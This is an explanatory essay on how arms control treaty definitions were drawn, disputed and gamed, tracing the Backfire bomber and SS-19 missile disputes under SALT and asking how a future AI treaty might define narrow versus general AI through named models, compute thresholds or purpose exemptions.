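# How treaty definitions are disputed and gamed, from the Backfire bomber to narrow and general AI

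## What a treaty definition has to do

An arms control treaty usually limits one class of weapon and permits others. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ceiling on their long-range nuclear forces that counted bombers fit for an intercontinental mission but not shorter-range ones. Negotiators had to decide where to divide the two classes, and each government wanted its own borderline weapons to fall outside the ceiling. Some proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence would similarly restrict general AI systems and permit narrow ones.

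A treaty definition has to lead both parties to classify weapons the same way, or each will accuse the other of cheating while believing itself innocent. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the body that handled such accusations, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the parties must agree on what they are limiting and how far.

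The definition also has to rest on something the other side can check. In 1964, Graybeal recalled, Washington proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, and Moscow refused, ostensibly because the freeze required extensive inspection on Soviet soil. He thought Soviet inferiority at the time was probably another reason. Around 1966, American planners stopped trying to limit missiles and turned to launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from, because their intelligence systems could monitor launchers more easily than missiles. Although an empty silo threatens nobody, launchers became the main thing the two sides counted because each could see the other's.

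### Three ways to draw the line

Negotiators can define what a treaty restricts by naming the items, setting a measurement, or describing a purpose. The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) uses all three methods in one paragraph, which defines the heavy bombers that counted against its limits.

The definition begins with a list of named aircraft: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. A list leaves little room for argument, since an aircraft is either on it or not. Even so, the parties added a note matching the Soviet names to the American names for the same aircraft, Bear and Bison. The annotated *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes this note with the other agreed interpretations. But a list covers only what exists when the parties sign.

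A definition based on a measured property covers more than a list of named systems. Any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres counted as a heavy bomber, whatever its name. The treaty also defined intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by range, with a threshold of 5,500 kilometres. Negotiators took that figure from the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, so it marks a real difference in what a missile can hit. Most thresholds are more arbitrary. They also need an agreed method of measurement. For example, the parties had to specify that a cruise missile's range meant the farthest it could fly in its standard design mode before the fuel ran out. Even then, a designer who knows the threshold can build a system that falls just below it.

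The negotiators defined future heavy bombers by purpose. A new type would count if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior" to the aircraft on the list. This rule is hard to escape by renaming or redesigning an aircraft, but somebody has to judge what the aircraft can do, and the negotiators left the criteria for later agreement. Three months after the signing, Graybeal told the senators that the task of setting them had "met with difficulty within the U.S. Government" and that nobody had yet tried to negotiate them with the Soviets. The lack of criteria matters more as the list ages, because each new type has to be judged under the clause that the parties left vaguest.

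### SALT in outline

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. In May 1972 they produced two agreements, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement stopped both sides from starting new fixed ICBM launchers. Talks on a longer-lasting and broader treaty began that November. Two years later, at Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be systems with MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each sent to its own target). According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, much remained unsettled, including whether a new Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire should count towards the 2,400.

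President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. By then the 2,400 ceiling contained three lower ones, and each ceiling needed its own rule about what counted. The lower ceilings were 1,320 for MIRVed missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles, 1,200 for MIRVed missiles alone, and 820 for land-based MIRVed missiles.

The overall limit was also to fall to 2,250, but accounts differ on when. Article III of the treaty sets the lower figure from January 1, 1981, and Article XI allows until December 31 of that year to finish dismantling. That probably explains why FAS puts the reduction at the end of 1981. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) gives January 1, 1985, which does not match the treaty.

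The treaty never entered into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote, and the Senate never voted. Both governments still declared that they would observe the limits as long as the other did. President Ronald Reagan kept to this policy while accusing Moscow of violating it. In May 1986, some months after the treaty would have expired, he announced that the SALT limits would no longer govern American forces. The unratified treaty's definitions had by then shaped both countries' nuclear arsenals, and the arguments between them, for almost seven years.

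Under SALT, each side monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which the treaty calls national technical means, rather than by sending inspectors to missile bases. In Article XV the parties promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Much of the useful information came from flight tests, when a missile radios data about its performance to the ground and the other side can listen in. Properties that neither photographs nor tests revealed were therefore poor choices for a definition.

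When the sensors turned up something odd, either government could raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two had set up in December 1972. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes sessions in Geneva at least twice a year, held in private so that the two sides could be frank about their weapons. The Commission's charter covered breaches and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Graybeal valued the privacy because the commissioners could discuss a puzzling fact before outsiders pronounced it a violation. Nobody on the Commission could rule against either government, so a question closed only when both were satisfied or one gave up.

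### Violation, ambiguity and gaming

The State Department's 1979 account of SALT I, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, describes several kinds of cases, though people who argue about compliance tend to call everything a violation.

A violation is a breach of a rule whose meaning both sides accept. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union put additional missile launchers on submarines if it dismantled older launchers by an agreed procedure and deadline. In early 1976 it had 51 to dismantle and missed the deadline on 41. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by June 1 and to begin no more sea trials of submarines with replacement launchers until then, and they kept both promises.

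When a case is ambiguous, the other side cannot tell whether a breach has happened. In 1973 the United States found that the Soviets were building silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. If the silos were for ICBMs, they broke the ban on new launchers. Moscow replied that they were hardened launch-control posts, which the treaty allowed. American analysts came to agree as more intelligence arrived, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977, after about four years of suspicion.

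Gaming means keeping to the wording of a rule while gaining the capability it was written to restrict. The Interim Agreement barred converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the parties had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, based on the missile's volume, which the Soviet delegation did not accept. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19. Washington complained about the missile's size in 1975, but the State Department conceded that it was not a violation.

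It is harder to say whether the SS-19 was a trick. Many in Washington thought it defeated the purpose of the rule, but the Soviets had openly declined to adopt that purpose, at least in the form the Americans wanted. Graybeal thought the "spirit" of an agreement was an American invention that meant little in Moscow, where the letter counted. He did not think the Soviets would sign a treaty they planned to cheat on, but he expected them to go as far as its terms allowed.

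Graybeal wanted clear, agreed terms, but he also warned that an exact number can encourage the other side to design around it. His example was the ABM Treaty, which forbade testing ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", that is, against long-range missiles. The general phrase left the Americans free to object to whatever worried them, while with a precise threshold Soviet engineers would have known how much they could do.

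Either side can exploit vague wording. From 1973 the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The United States said they were there to keep out the weather, but the Soviets called them deliberate concealment. The Americans denied this and cut the shelters to nearly half the size. The Soviets complained again, and in May 1979 the Americans stopped using them. The dispute lasted for years because the two sides had no agreed measure of how much cover was too much.

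### The AI boundary

Five terms recur in proposals for an AI treaty. Narrow AI is competent at one task or a limited set of related tasks, such as looking for tumours in breast scans. General AI is competent across a wide range of unrelated tasks. A chatbot that drafts contracts, debugs software and translates Korean at least approaches this. The dispute is over how wide the range must be for a system to count as general.

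A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that its developer or others then adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, ran in a chatbot and in other companies' tutoring and coding products. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-4 was the first model estimated to have used more than 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 there were about thirty such models. Post-training is further training of an existing model, as when a hospital trains a general language model on radiology reports. The resulting model may have a narrow job but keep most of its general abilities, and a treaty definition that separates narrow from general AI would have to classify such cases.

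An AI treaty could draw a line in all the old ways, by naming particular models, setting a threshold of training compute, or permitting AI by purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superhuman AI to end in catastrophe, has published a *Summary* of a draft agreement that combines compute thresholds with an exemption for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. MIRI would police the agreement mainly by tracking AI chips, because software is so hard to monitor. SALT's negotiators counted launchers for much the same reason.

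No such treaty exists. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed only to hold talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). A planned channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

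Some key terms already lack a public definition or have conflicting ones. Bessent's version, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), rules out autonomy for "major military actions", but nobody has publicly defined "major". He also spoke of "SI", for superintelligence, which the Trump administration uses to mean artificial intelligence in general, while MIRI's draft uses "superintelligence" to mean machines that surpass human beings. A ban on superintelligence as MIRI defines it would stop a handful of laboratories, but the administration's usage would extend the ban to software that reads breast scans.

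There is no AI treaty to study, so the nearest evidence is how states treated the definitions they wrote for missiles and bombers. Judging by that record, would governments dispute the line between narrow and general AI and build systems right up to it in the same way? Would any kind of wording hold up better than the definitions of the 1970s did?

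## Heavy bomber: the Backfire dispute

The Backfire is a twin-engined Soviet bomber with wings that swing back for fast flight. The Tupolev design bureau named it the Tu-22M, as if it were a version of an older medium bomber, though it was almost entirely new. Tupolev designed it to bomb targets in the regions around the Soviet Union and to attack American aircraft carriers. It might also have reached the United States if it took off with full tanks, flew high and slow, and did not have to fly home. From 1974 to 1979, Washington and Moscow argued over whether that made it a heavy bomber.

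Croker wrote the case study *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* as a US Air Force colonel at a State Department seminar in 1979-80. He ranked the Backfire among the longest-running and most bitter issues of SALT II, though not among the major ones.

### What the treaty counted

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines heavy bombers as the four aircraft it lists (the B-52, B-1, Bear and Bison), future types that could match them, bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and any type equipped for ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

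A "bomber" here means an aeroplane originally built to carry bombs or missiles. Article VIII forbids either side to convert other aircraft into heavy bombers, so neither could evade the definition by converting an airliner. If a type qualifies as a heavy bomber, every aircraft of that type counts, except variants whose visible features show that they cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission.

None of these provisions covered the Backfire, which the negotiators left off the list. The clause on future types hardly fitted an aircraft that had reached operational units in 1974. That clause also lacked a working test, because the parties had left the criteria to the Standing Consultative Commission. The Backfire's missiles seemed too short-ranged for the cruise missile clause. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a critical paper from a conservative think tank, put their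 operational range at 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres), but said their maximum range was reportedly much longer.

The cruise missile clause nearly contained a loophole, because for a long time the Americans wanted it to cover only nuclear-armed missiles. In November 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, asked what would happen if the Soviets armed Backfires with long-range cruise missiles and called the warheads conventional. American intelligence could not be confident of telling conventional warheads from nuclear ones. According to Croker, Carter then agreed that conventional cruise missiles should count too, which restricted American ones as well.

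The treaty defines ICBMs by range, and negotiators might have done the same for bombers. One obstacle was that the two sides meant different things by "strategic". When the talks opened in 1969, the Americans used the word for weapons with intercontinental range, while the Soviets used it for any weapon that could hit the other side's homeland, wherever it was launched from. The Soviet definition would have included American fighter-bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers, which the Americans called forward-based systems and refused to count.

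The American delegation could not agree even among themselves on a definition of "heavy bomber". In 1975 a working group under General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to write one. By May the argument had become so heated that the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, ordered his delegation to stop trying.

### How far it could fly

American analysts had to estimate the Backfire's range without access to the aircraft. A satellite first photographed one at the Kazan aircraft factory in August 1969, and later pictures let analysts measure it against aircraft whose size they knew. They used its dimensions to estimate its internal volume, then used the volume to estimate how much fuel it held. They also had to assume how efficiently the engines burned fuel and what kind of route the crew would fly, and an error at any step affected the range estimate.

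Much of the dispute came from estimates of how much fuel the Backfire could carry. A trade-press table that the Heritage Foundation reproduced put the figure at 68 tonnes. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, a 1992 Tupolev fact sheet gave the true figure as 54 tonnes. In the late 1970s, Bill Sweetman, a writer at the British magazine *Flight International*, had used a grainy photograph and a calculator to estimate 50 tonnes. He reasoned that the thin outer wings could not hold much fuel, and that tanks far forward in the body would upset the aircraft's balance as they emptied.

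A bomber's range depends on its altitude and speed almost as much as on its fuel. It flies farthest at high altitude and below the speed of sound. The Backfire's swing wings and pointed shape suggested that its crews meant to approach low or dash at supersonic speed, both of which burn fuel quickly. In the same trade-press table, flying low near the target cut the aircraft's combat radius from 6,000 to 4,250 kilometres. Both figures were far too high, but the difference between them gives a rough idea of the range lost.

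Combat radius is the distance a bomber can go and still return, so it is roughly half the range. A crew that does not intend to return can reach targets about twice as far away. Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's defence secretary, said that Backfires could cover virtually all of the United States without refuelling or starting from Arctic bases if they flew one-way missions and landed in third countries. With Arctic bases and refuelling, he said, they could hit much the same targets and return to those bases.

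Every Backfire the Americans had seen by 1976 had a probe for refuelling in flight, and with a tanker it could certainly reach the United States. But the Soviet Union had few tankers. The Heritage Foundation counted 45 to 50 converted Bisons and warned of a new tanker based on a transport aircraft, while the treaty lists 31 Bison tankers. American negotiators were also reluctant to press the issue of refuelling, because their own bombers depended heavily on it and Washington wanted to keep its tanker fleet out of the talks. The intelligence figures they first used in Geneva were therefore for unrefuelled flight.

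In the early 1970s most American estimates of the Backfire's range roughly agreed. Then the CIA recalculated it with new intelligence and help from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, and got a much lower figure. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, asked why two other aircraft companies, the Royal Air Force and his own service's technical division had all produced higher estimates. The CIA replied that all four had started from the same unproven assumptions: that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engine was an improved version of a supersonic airliner's, and that the aerodynamics were ideal. If the CIA was right, the agreement among the four estimates was weak evidence that they were correct.

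Keegan also argued that the redesigned production model flew farther because it had a larger wing. The CIA cited an unpublished NASA study that found the extra drag cancelled the gain. A naval intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

By the end of 1976, the CIA and the State Department estimated the Backfire's unrefuelled range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles (6,528 to 7,686 kilometres) and described its ability to attack the United States as marginal. The Air Force estimated the range at 5,400 nautical miles (10,001 kilometres). Both the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, called the bomber's ability to attack the United States significant. The agencies differed much less about how the Soviets were using the aircraft.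 Even the DIA thought that its current missions were attacks around the Soviet periphery and at sea. Only the Air Force expected some Backfires to have targets in the continental United States.

Each camp suspected the other of distorting the evidence. Newspapers alleged that the CIA had lowered its range estimate to help the administration get a treaty. The CIA's *Reckless Concession* includes one such article, which the agency's director forwarded to the White House with a note that it made him want to climb a wall. In a second-hand account, a McDonnell Douglas engineer later told Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless its team changed their numbers. Robert Clark, who has written a textbook on intelligence analysis, offers a more mundane explanation: an American bomber of that size could easily have had intercontinental range, but Soviet bombers used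 more fuel.

After the Cold War, it became known that the Backfire's real range was about 3,700 nautical miles (6,800 kilometres), near the bottom of the CIA's bracket. The Air Force had overstated it by nearly half. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* that the Pentagon's DIA had already lowered its estimate in 1985 to within the CIA's earlier bracket. Some officials thought this undercut the Reagan administration, which was still telling the Soviets in Geneva that the Backfire was an intercontinental weapon.

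Even the correct range would not have settled the classification, because the parties would still have had to choose a threshold, knowing which aircraft it would include. The Heritage Foundation treated an unrefuelled range of about 6,000 kilometres as the usual threshold for a strategic bomber. By that test, the Backfire was a heavy bomber on both the CIA's lowest estimate and its true range, but a threshold of 8,000 kilometres would have excluded it on both.

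### From Vladivostok to Vienna

The published Vladivostok accord of November 1974 did not mention bombers by name. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told reporters immediately afterwards that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111, a smaller American bomber, was a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the talks, objected, and Kissinger let the delegation in Geneva raise the Backfire after all. In early 1975 each side presented a draft treaty, and only the American draft included the Backfire.

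In Moscow in January 1976, Brezhnev guaranteed that the Backfire had a "maximum operational" radius of 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres. Kissinger reported in *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant* that he had asked what flight profile the figure assumed and how far the aircraft could fly at high altitude below the speed of sound. A Soviet general only repeated the guarantee. Doubling the radius gives a range of at most 4,800 kilometres, about 2,000 kilometres less than the figure that later became known. The Soviet figure may have been accurate for a low or fast mission with a full load, but the Americans could not check it without the flight profile.

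Kissinger tried to use the number anyway. It was close to the 2,500-kilometre range limit the Americans proposed for cruise missiles on surface ships, so he offered a trade in a separate five-year agreement. The Soviets would deploy no more than 275 Backfires up to the end of 1982, and the Americans no more than 25 ships with cruise missiles. Brezhnev did not reject the idea outright, but he and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, insisted that the Backfire was not strategic. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, "guaranteed" that the Politburo would never agree to count the aircraft, because its supporters had argued for it there as a weapon for use around the Soviet periphery.

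A limit of 275 probably would not have required the Soviets to give up any aircraft. The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983), a count from satellite photographs, found that the factory had built only about 223 by July 1982. Moscow seems to have objected less to the number than to admitting that the Backfire belonged in a strategic agreement. Ford's officials drafted another package, which the Soviets also refused, and Ford gave up on a treaty in 1976, an election year.

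The Carter administration soon stopped trying to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber. Defence Secretary Harold Brown thought American cruise missiles mattered far more, and the State Department believed the Soviets would never give way. Brezhnev had told two American administrations that the aircraft was not a heavy bomber, and he treated further demands as a slight on his honour. Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected, and in 1978 their chairman, General David Jones, proposed that the United States either count the Backfire or pay for much stronger defences against it. One of Carter's staff suggested building an American equivalent. Jones disliked the idea, but that September Carter told Gromyko that the United States reserved the right to build one.

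The two sides still had to decide what the Soviets would promise and where the promises would be recorded. In September 1977 Gromyko offered a letter of assurances outside the treaty. American officials drew up a list of twelve assurances they wanted, and Cyrus Vance, now secretary of state, reportedly found it so ridiculous that he passed it to a subordinate. In April 1978 Vance asked for a constant production rate, a ban on bases close to the United States and limits on training. Gromyko accepted only part of this.

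By February 1979 the Americans had a Soviet draft, which the *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership* quotes in full. The draft described the Backfire as a medium-range bomber. It said the Soviets would not increase the plane's radius of action so that it could strike the United States, give it that ability by any other means, including refuelling in flight, or raise production above "the present rate". The draft gave no figure for that rate. The Americans told Moscow they would announce it as 30 a year and expected the Soviets not to contradict them.

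Brezhnev handed over the written statement at the Vienna summit on June 16, 1979. Carter asked him to confirm the figure of 30, and Gromyko refused to answer. The argument continued the next day, when Carter thumped the table and said he had come to Vienna believing the matter was closed. Brezhnev finally confirmed that the present rate meant 30, and complained that this was "another Soviet concession". Carter declared that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of the Soviet commitments and considered them essential to the obligations under it.

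The Americans may not have realised how much the missing number mattered. By the CIA's later count, the factory built 31 Backfires in the year to July 1978 but only 22 in the following year, probably because it was preparing to build a new model. The "present rate" could have meant either. The Americans insisted on 30 a year, which gave them a figure they could check but allowed more aircraft than the factory had just produced.

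The promise about radius was weaker. It covered round trips to the United States but did not directly address one-way flights, the only unrefuelled missions that worried most American analysts. The two sides also did not agree on how far the Soviets could improve the aircraft. The White House told the Senate in August that any significant increase in its range or payload would be inconsistent with the assurances. The Soviets replied that American interpretations did not bind them.

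### What each Backfire would have cost

The treaty came with a table of agreed figures for November 1, 1978. They explain why Soviet negotiators were so stubborn.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The Soviet total, which excluded the Backfire, was 104 above the first ceiling of 2,400 and 254 above the later one of 2,250. The Soviets therefore already had to scrap weapons, and they would have had to scrap one more for every Backfire that counted. The American total was 116 below the first ceiling and only 34 above the second.

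By July 1979 the Soviets had about 131 Backfires, including prototypes. Counting them all would have raised the Soviet total to 2,635. To get down to 2,250, the Soviets would then have had to cut 385 instead of 254. At 30 a year, the factory could build about 195 more Backfires by the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire. Counting those too would have raised the required cuts to 580. A rule that counted every aircraft of a type would also have included the navy's many Backfires.

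The State Department expected that if the United States insisted on counting the Backfire, the Soviets would demand that the FB-111 and the forward-based systems count too. It thought the United States would then lose far more than it gained. One proposal in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each FB-111 as half. The committee rejected it because the Soviets would have refused a treaty on those terms.

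### A loophole or an inflated threat

The treaty's opponents said the United States had let a fleet of strategic bombers through a gap in the definition. In a draft report, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the Soviets had promised not to give the Backfire abilities it already had. The committee expected the Soviets to have nearly 400 Backfires by the time the treaty expired, and said the treaty let the Soviet programme continue much as it would have without a treaty. A House panel calculated that 400 Backfires would add 25 to 30 per cent to the explosive power Soviet forces could deliver.

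Some of this was right. Every American agency thought the Backfire could reach the United States under at least some conditions. The production limit allowed the factory to keep working at about its best recent pace. The Soviets had promised not to use refuelling to give the aircraft intercontinental reach, but the aircraft still carried a refuelling probe. The forecast of 400 was less sound, because the factory would have needed to build about 41 a year to get there from 131 in mid-1979, well above the promised limit.

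Other officials thought that opponents were using the Backfire to defeat a treaty they disliked for other reasons. Brown's arms control staff called it either the world's best medium bomber or its worst heavy one, and said that in a nuclear war it could only hit targets that Soviet missiles had already destroyed. Senator Sam Nunn, who was neutral on the treaty, considered the Backfire far from the most dangerous issue. But a bomber that can reach Chicago is easier to explain to voters than missile throw-weight, and Croker found that senators who wanted a public reason to vote no could use the Backfire.

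The later evidence mostly favours the officials. The aircraft's range was close to the CIA's lower figure. The Space Review notes that the Soviets did not base it as a strategic bomber or build up the tanker fleet it would have needed. In mid-1983 the satellite count showed 102 Backfires with naval aviation and 106 with the Soviet air force's long-range units. Work on the aircraft began in the mid-1960s, and a satellite had photographed it before the SALT talks opened, so Tupolev did not design it to evade the treaty.

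Still, the opponents had found a weakness. The treaty itself did not stop the Soviets from giving the Backfire bigger fuel tanks or better engines. The Americans were relying on a statement that the Soviets had drafted, plus one number that was added orally. The Foreign Relations Committee supported the treaty but wanted ratification to depend on the Soviets' explicit agreement that the statement was legally binding. The Senate never voted on the treaty, so the Soviets never had to say whether they agreed.

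### After Vienna

In 1979 Senator Carl Levin wondered whether the United States would abandon the treaty if the Soviets built 31 or 32 Backfires in a year instead of 30. By 1983 some American intelligence officials suspected that production had exceeded the limit, and analysts reviewed the summer satellite photographs. They counted 122 aircraft built in the four years after the Vienna summit, an average of 30.5 a year, including 31 in each of two years.

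The promise contained a number, so the analysts could settle a dispute over a single aircraft by counting, which they could not have done for a dispute about intentions. Their count was still inexact, because it ran from July to July and left out aircraft that the Soviets had used for structural tests.

In START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced both countries' long-range forces, negotiators again kept the Backfire out of the heavy bomber total. This time a separate Soviet declaration limited the size of the fleet, not just the rate of production. The Space Review reports that the Soviets also agreed in a later arms control deal not to fit the aircraft with refuelling probes.

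Production of the Backfire ended in the early 1990s after just under 500 aircraft. Ukraine inherited about 60 and scrapped almost all of them. Russia kept flying its own, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed at least four at an air base near Irkutsk.

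## Heavy missile and new type: how much change makes a different weapon

The Backfire dispute concerned a single aircraft. Missiles were a harder problem for negotiators, because both countries kept replacing old missiles with improved ones in the same silos. Negotiators had to decide how large a missile could be before it fell into a restricted class, and how much engineers could change a missile before it counted as a new type.

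### A limit without a definition

In 1972 the biggest missile in the Soviet force was the SS-9. American planners feared that missiles of that size could carry enough payload to destroy American Minuteman silos. According to an Aerospace Corporation summary (2021), the Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, which stopped the Soviet Union from replacing its older missiles with ones like the SS-9.

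In the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of their missile silos. The Federation of American Scientists' copy includes the exchange that defined the word. On May 26, 1972, the day of the signing, Ambassador Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, stated that it meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding, which made the figure part of the bargain.

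The American delegation could not get the Soviets to agree on a definition of "heavy". The definition it announced on its own that day covered any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM in service.

The announcement bound nobody, because a state takes on a treaty obligation only by consenting to it. The Americans relied on the same principle that month. On May 17 Semenov declared that if America's NATO allies increased their missile submarine fleets, the Soviet Union would have the right to increase its own. Smith rejected the claim. If one side's declaration could bind the other, the United States would have had to accept the extra Soviet submarines.

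A unilateral statement can still work as a warning. On May 9 Smith had said that if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. In its statement on heavy missiles, the United States threatened no consequence and said only that it expected the Soviets to take its view into account.

### The SS-19 in the SS-11's silo

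By early 1975 American intelligence knew that the Soviets were replacing the SS-11, the largest light missile of 1972, with the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gives the SS-11's volume as 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's as about 100, an increase of some 45 per cent. The United States had told the Soviets that it would count any missile above 70 cubic metres as heavy. But American intelligence found no silo that the Soviets had enlarged by more than the agreed 10 to 15 per cent.

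The 15 per cent limit on increases in silo dimensions allowed larger increases in volume. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows in proportion to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Making it 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent to the volume, making it 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent, and doing both adds 52 per cent. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in 1972 that, given the background to the talks, the full increase was allowed in only one dimension, or possibly a combination of the two. Smith's agreed statement contained no such restriction.

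The limit also applied to the silo rather than the missile, so engineers could use any space the old missile had left empty. According to the Heritage Foundation, American policymakers had assumed that the Soviets could not fit a significantly larger missile into an SS-11 silo. The defence analyst Colin Gray pointed out that cold launch, which uses compressed gas to push a missile out of its silo, could raise the usable diameter by up to half. The Soviets did not need this technique for the SS-19, which they launched in the conventional way. Gray concluded that the missile violated only a unilateral American understanding of what "light" meant.

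The timing suggests that Moscow avoided a definition on purpose. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical paper in the CIA's files, dates the SS-19's first reported flight to early 1973, less than a year after the signing. Soviet designers must have been well into work on the missile when their delegation refused the American wording. But the Soviets refused openly, maintaining throughout the talks that the agreement did not need a definition, according to a State Department account quoted by the Heritage Foundation.

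According to the State Department, the United States raised the SS-19 with the Soviets mainly to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered for the next treaty, SALT II.

### The SS-19 becomes the yardstick

By 1979 the Soviets had deployed the SS-19 and the Americans had no legal ground for demanding its removal, so the negotiators defined heavy missiles by comparison with it. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979, Federation of American Scientists copy) defines a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by the date of signing. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight of what it delivers: the warheads in their protective shells, the devices that aim and release them, and decoys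 or other aids for getting past defences.

An agreed note, printed in NTI's *SALT II* (1979), identifies the RS-18 (the Soviet name for the SS-19) as the heaviest light missile by both measures. The treaty also banned any missile heavier than the SS-18, the heaviest heavy missile.

Both governments had now accepted a definition that covered missiles as well as silos and used weight, which is a better guide than volume to what a missile can deliver. In return, the United States accepted the SS-19 as a light missile. It also gained the right to build a light missile as heavy as the SS-19.

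The negotiators also tightened the silo rule. They allowed a silo's internal volume to increase by up to 32 per cent, almost exactly what a 15 per cent increase in diameter produces. They set the baseline as the silo's dimensions on May 26, 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later, so a state could not enlarge a silo by 32 per cent and then enlarge it again from the new size.

The critical paper in the CIA's files objected that the two sides had no agreed figures for the SS-19's launch-weight and throw-weight. American officials had described the line between light and heavy missiles as clear, but only Moscow knew exactly where it was. This was a defect, though a smaller one than having no definition. Analysts who use the same methods to estimate the weights of two missiles may get both wrong and still tell which is heavier, unless the weights are close.

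### One new missile each

The Carter administration also wanted to slow improvements in missile quality. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the administration first proposed a ban on all new types of ICBM, but the Soviets refused. The two sides settled on allowing one new type each, which let the United States go ahead with its planned MX missile. Ralph Earle, who helped negotiate the treaty, later called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits Washington had wanted.

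SALT II let each side flight-test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. Any other ICBM had to match a type that had flown by May 1, 1979. A missile counted as new if it differed from those types in any one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the kind of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 per cent

The 5 per cent limit applied to decreases as well as increases. The negotiators made an exception for missiles carrying fewer warheads or decoys, because otherwise reducing a missile's payload could have made it a prohibited new type. Such a missile was also allowed to carry less propellant.

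The table illustrates the rule with a hypothetical missile that flew before the deadline and two modified versions of it.

| | Original missile | Version inside the limit | Version outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3, all solid | 3, all solid | 3, all solid |
| Length | 20.0 m | 20.8 m (+4%) | 20.8 m (+4%) |
| Largest diameter | 2.00 m | 2.08 m (+4%) | 2.08 m (+4%) |
| Launch-weight | 50,000 kg | 52,000 kg (+4%) | 52,000 kg (+4%) |
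| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,050 kg (+5%) | 1,060 kg (+6%) |

A difference of ten kilograms in payload separates a permitted modernisation from a new type. The owner could build the heavier version only by using up the one new type it is allowed. The other side would have to detect the difference from intercepted test data and observations of the missile in flight.

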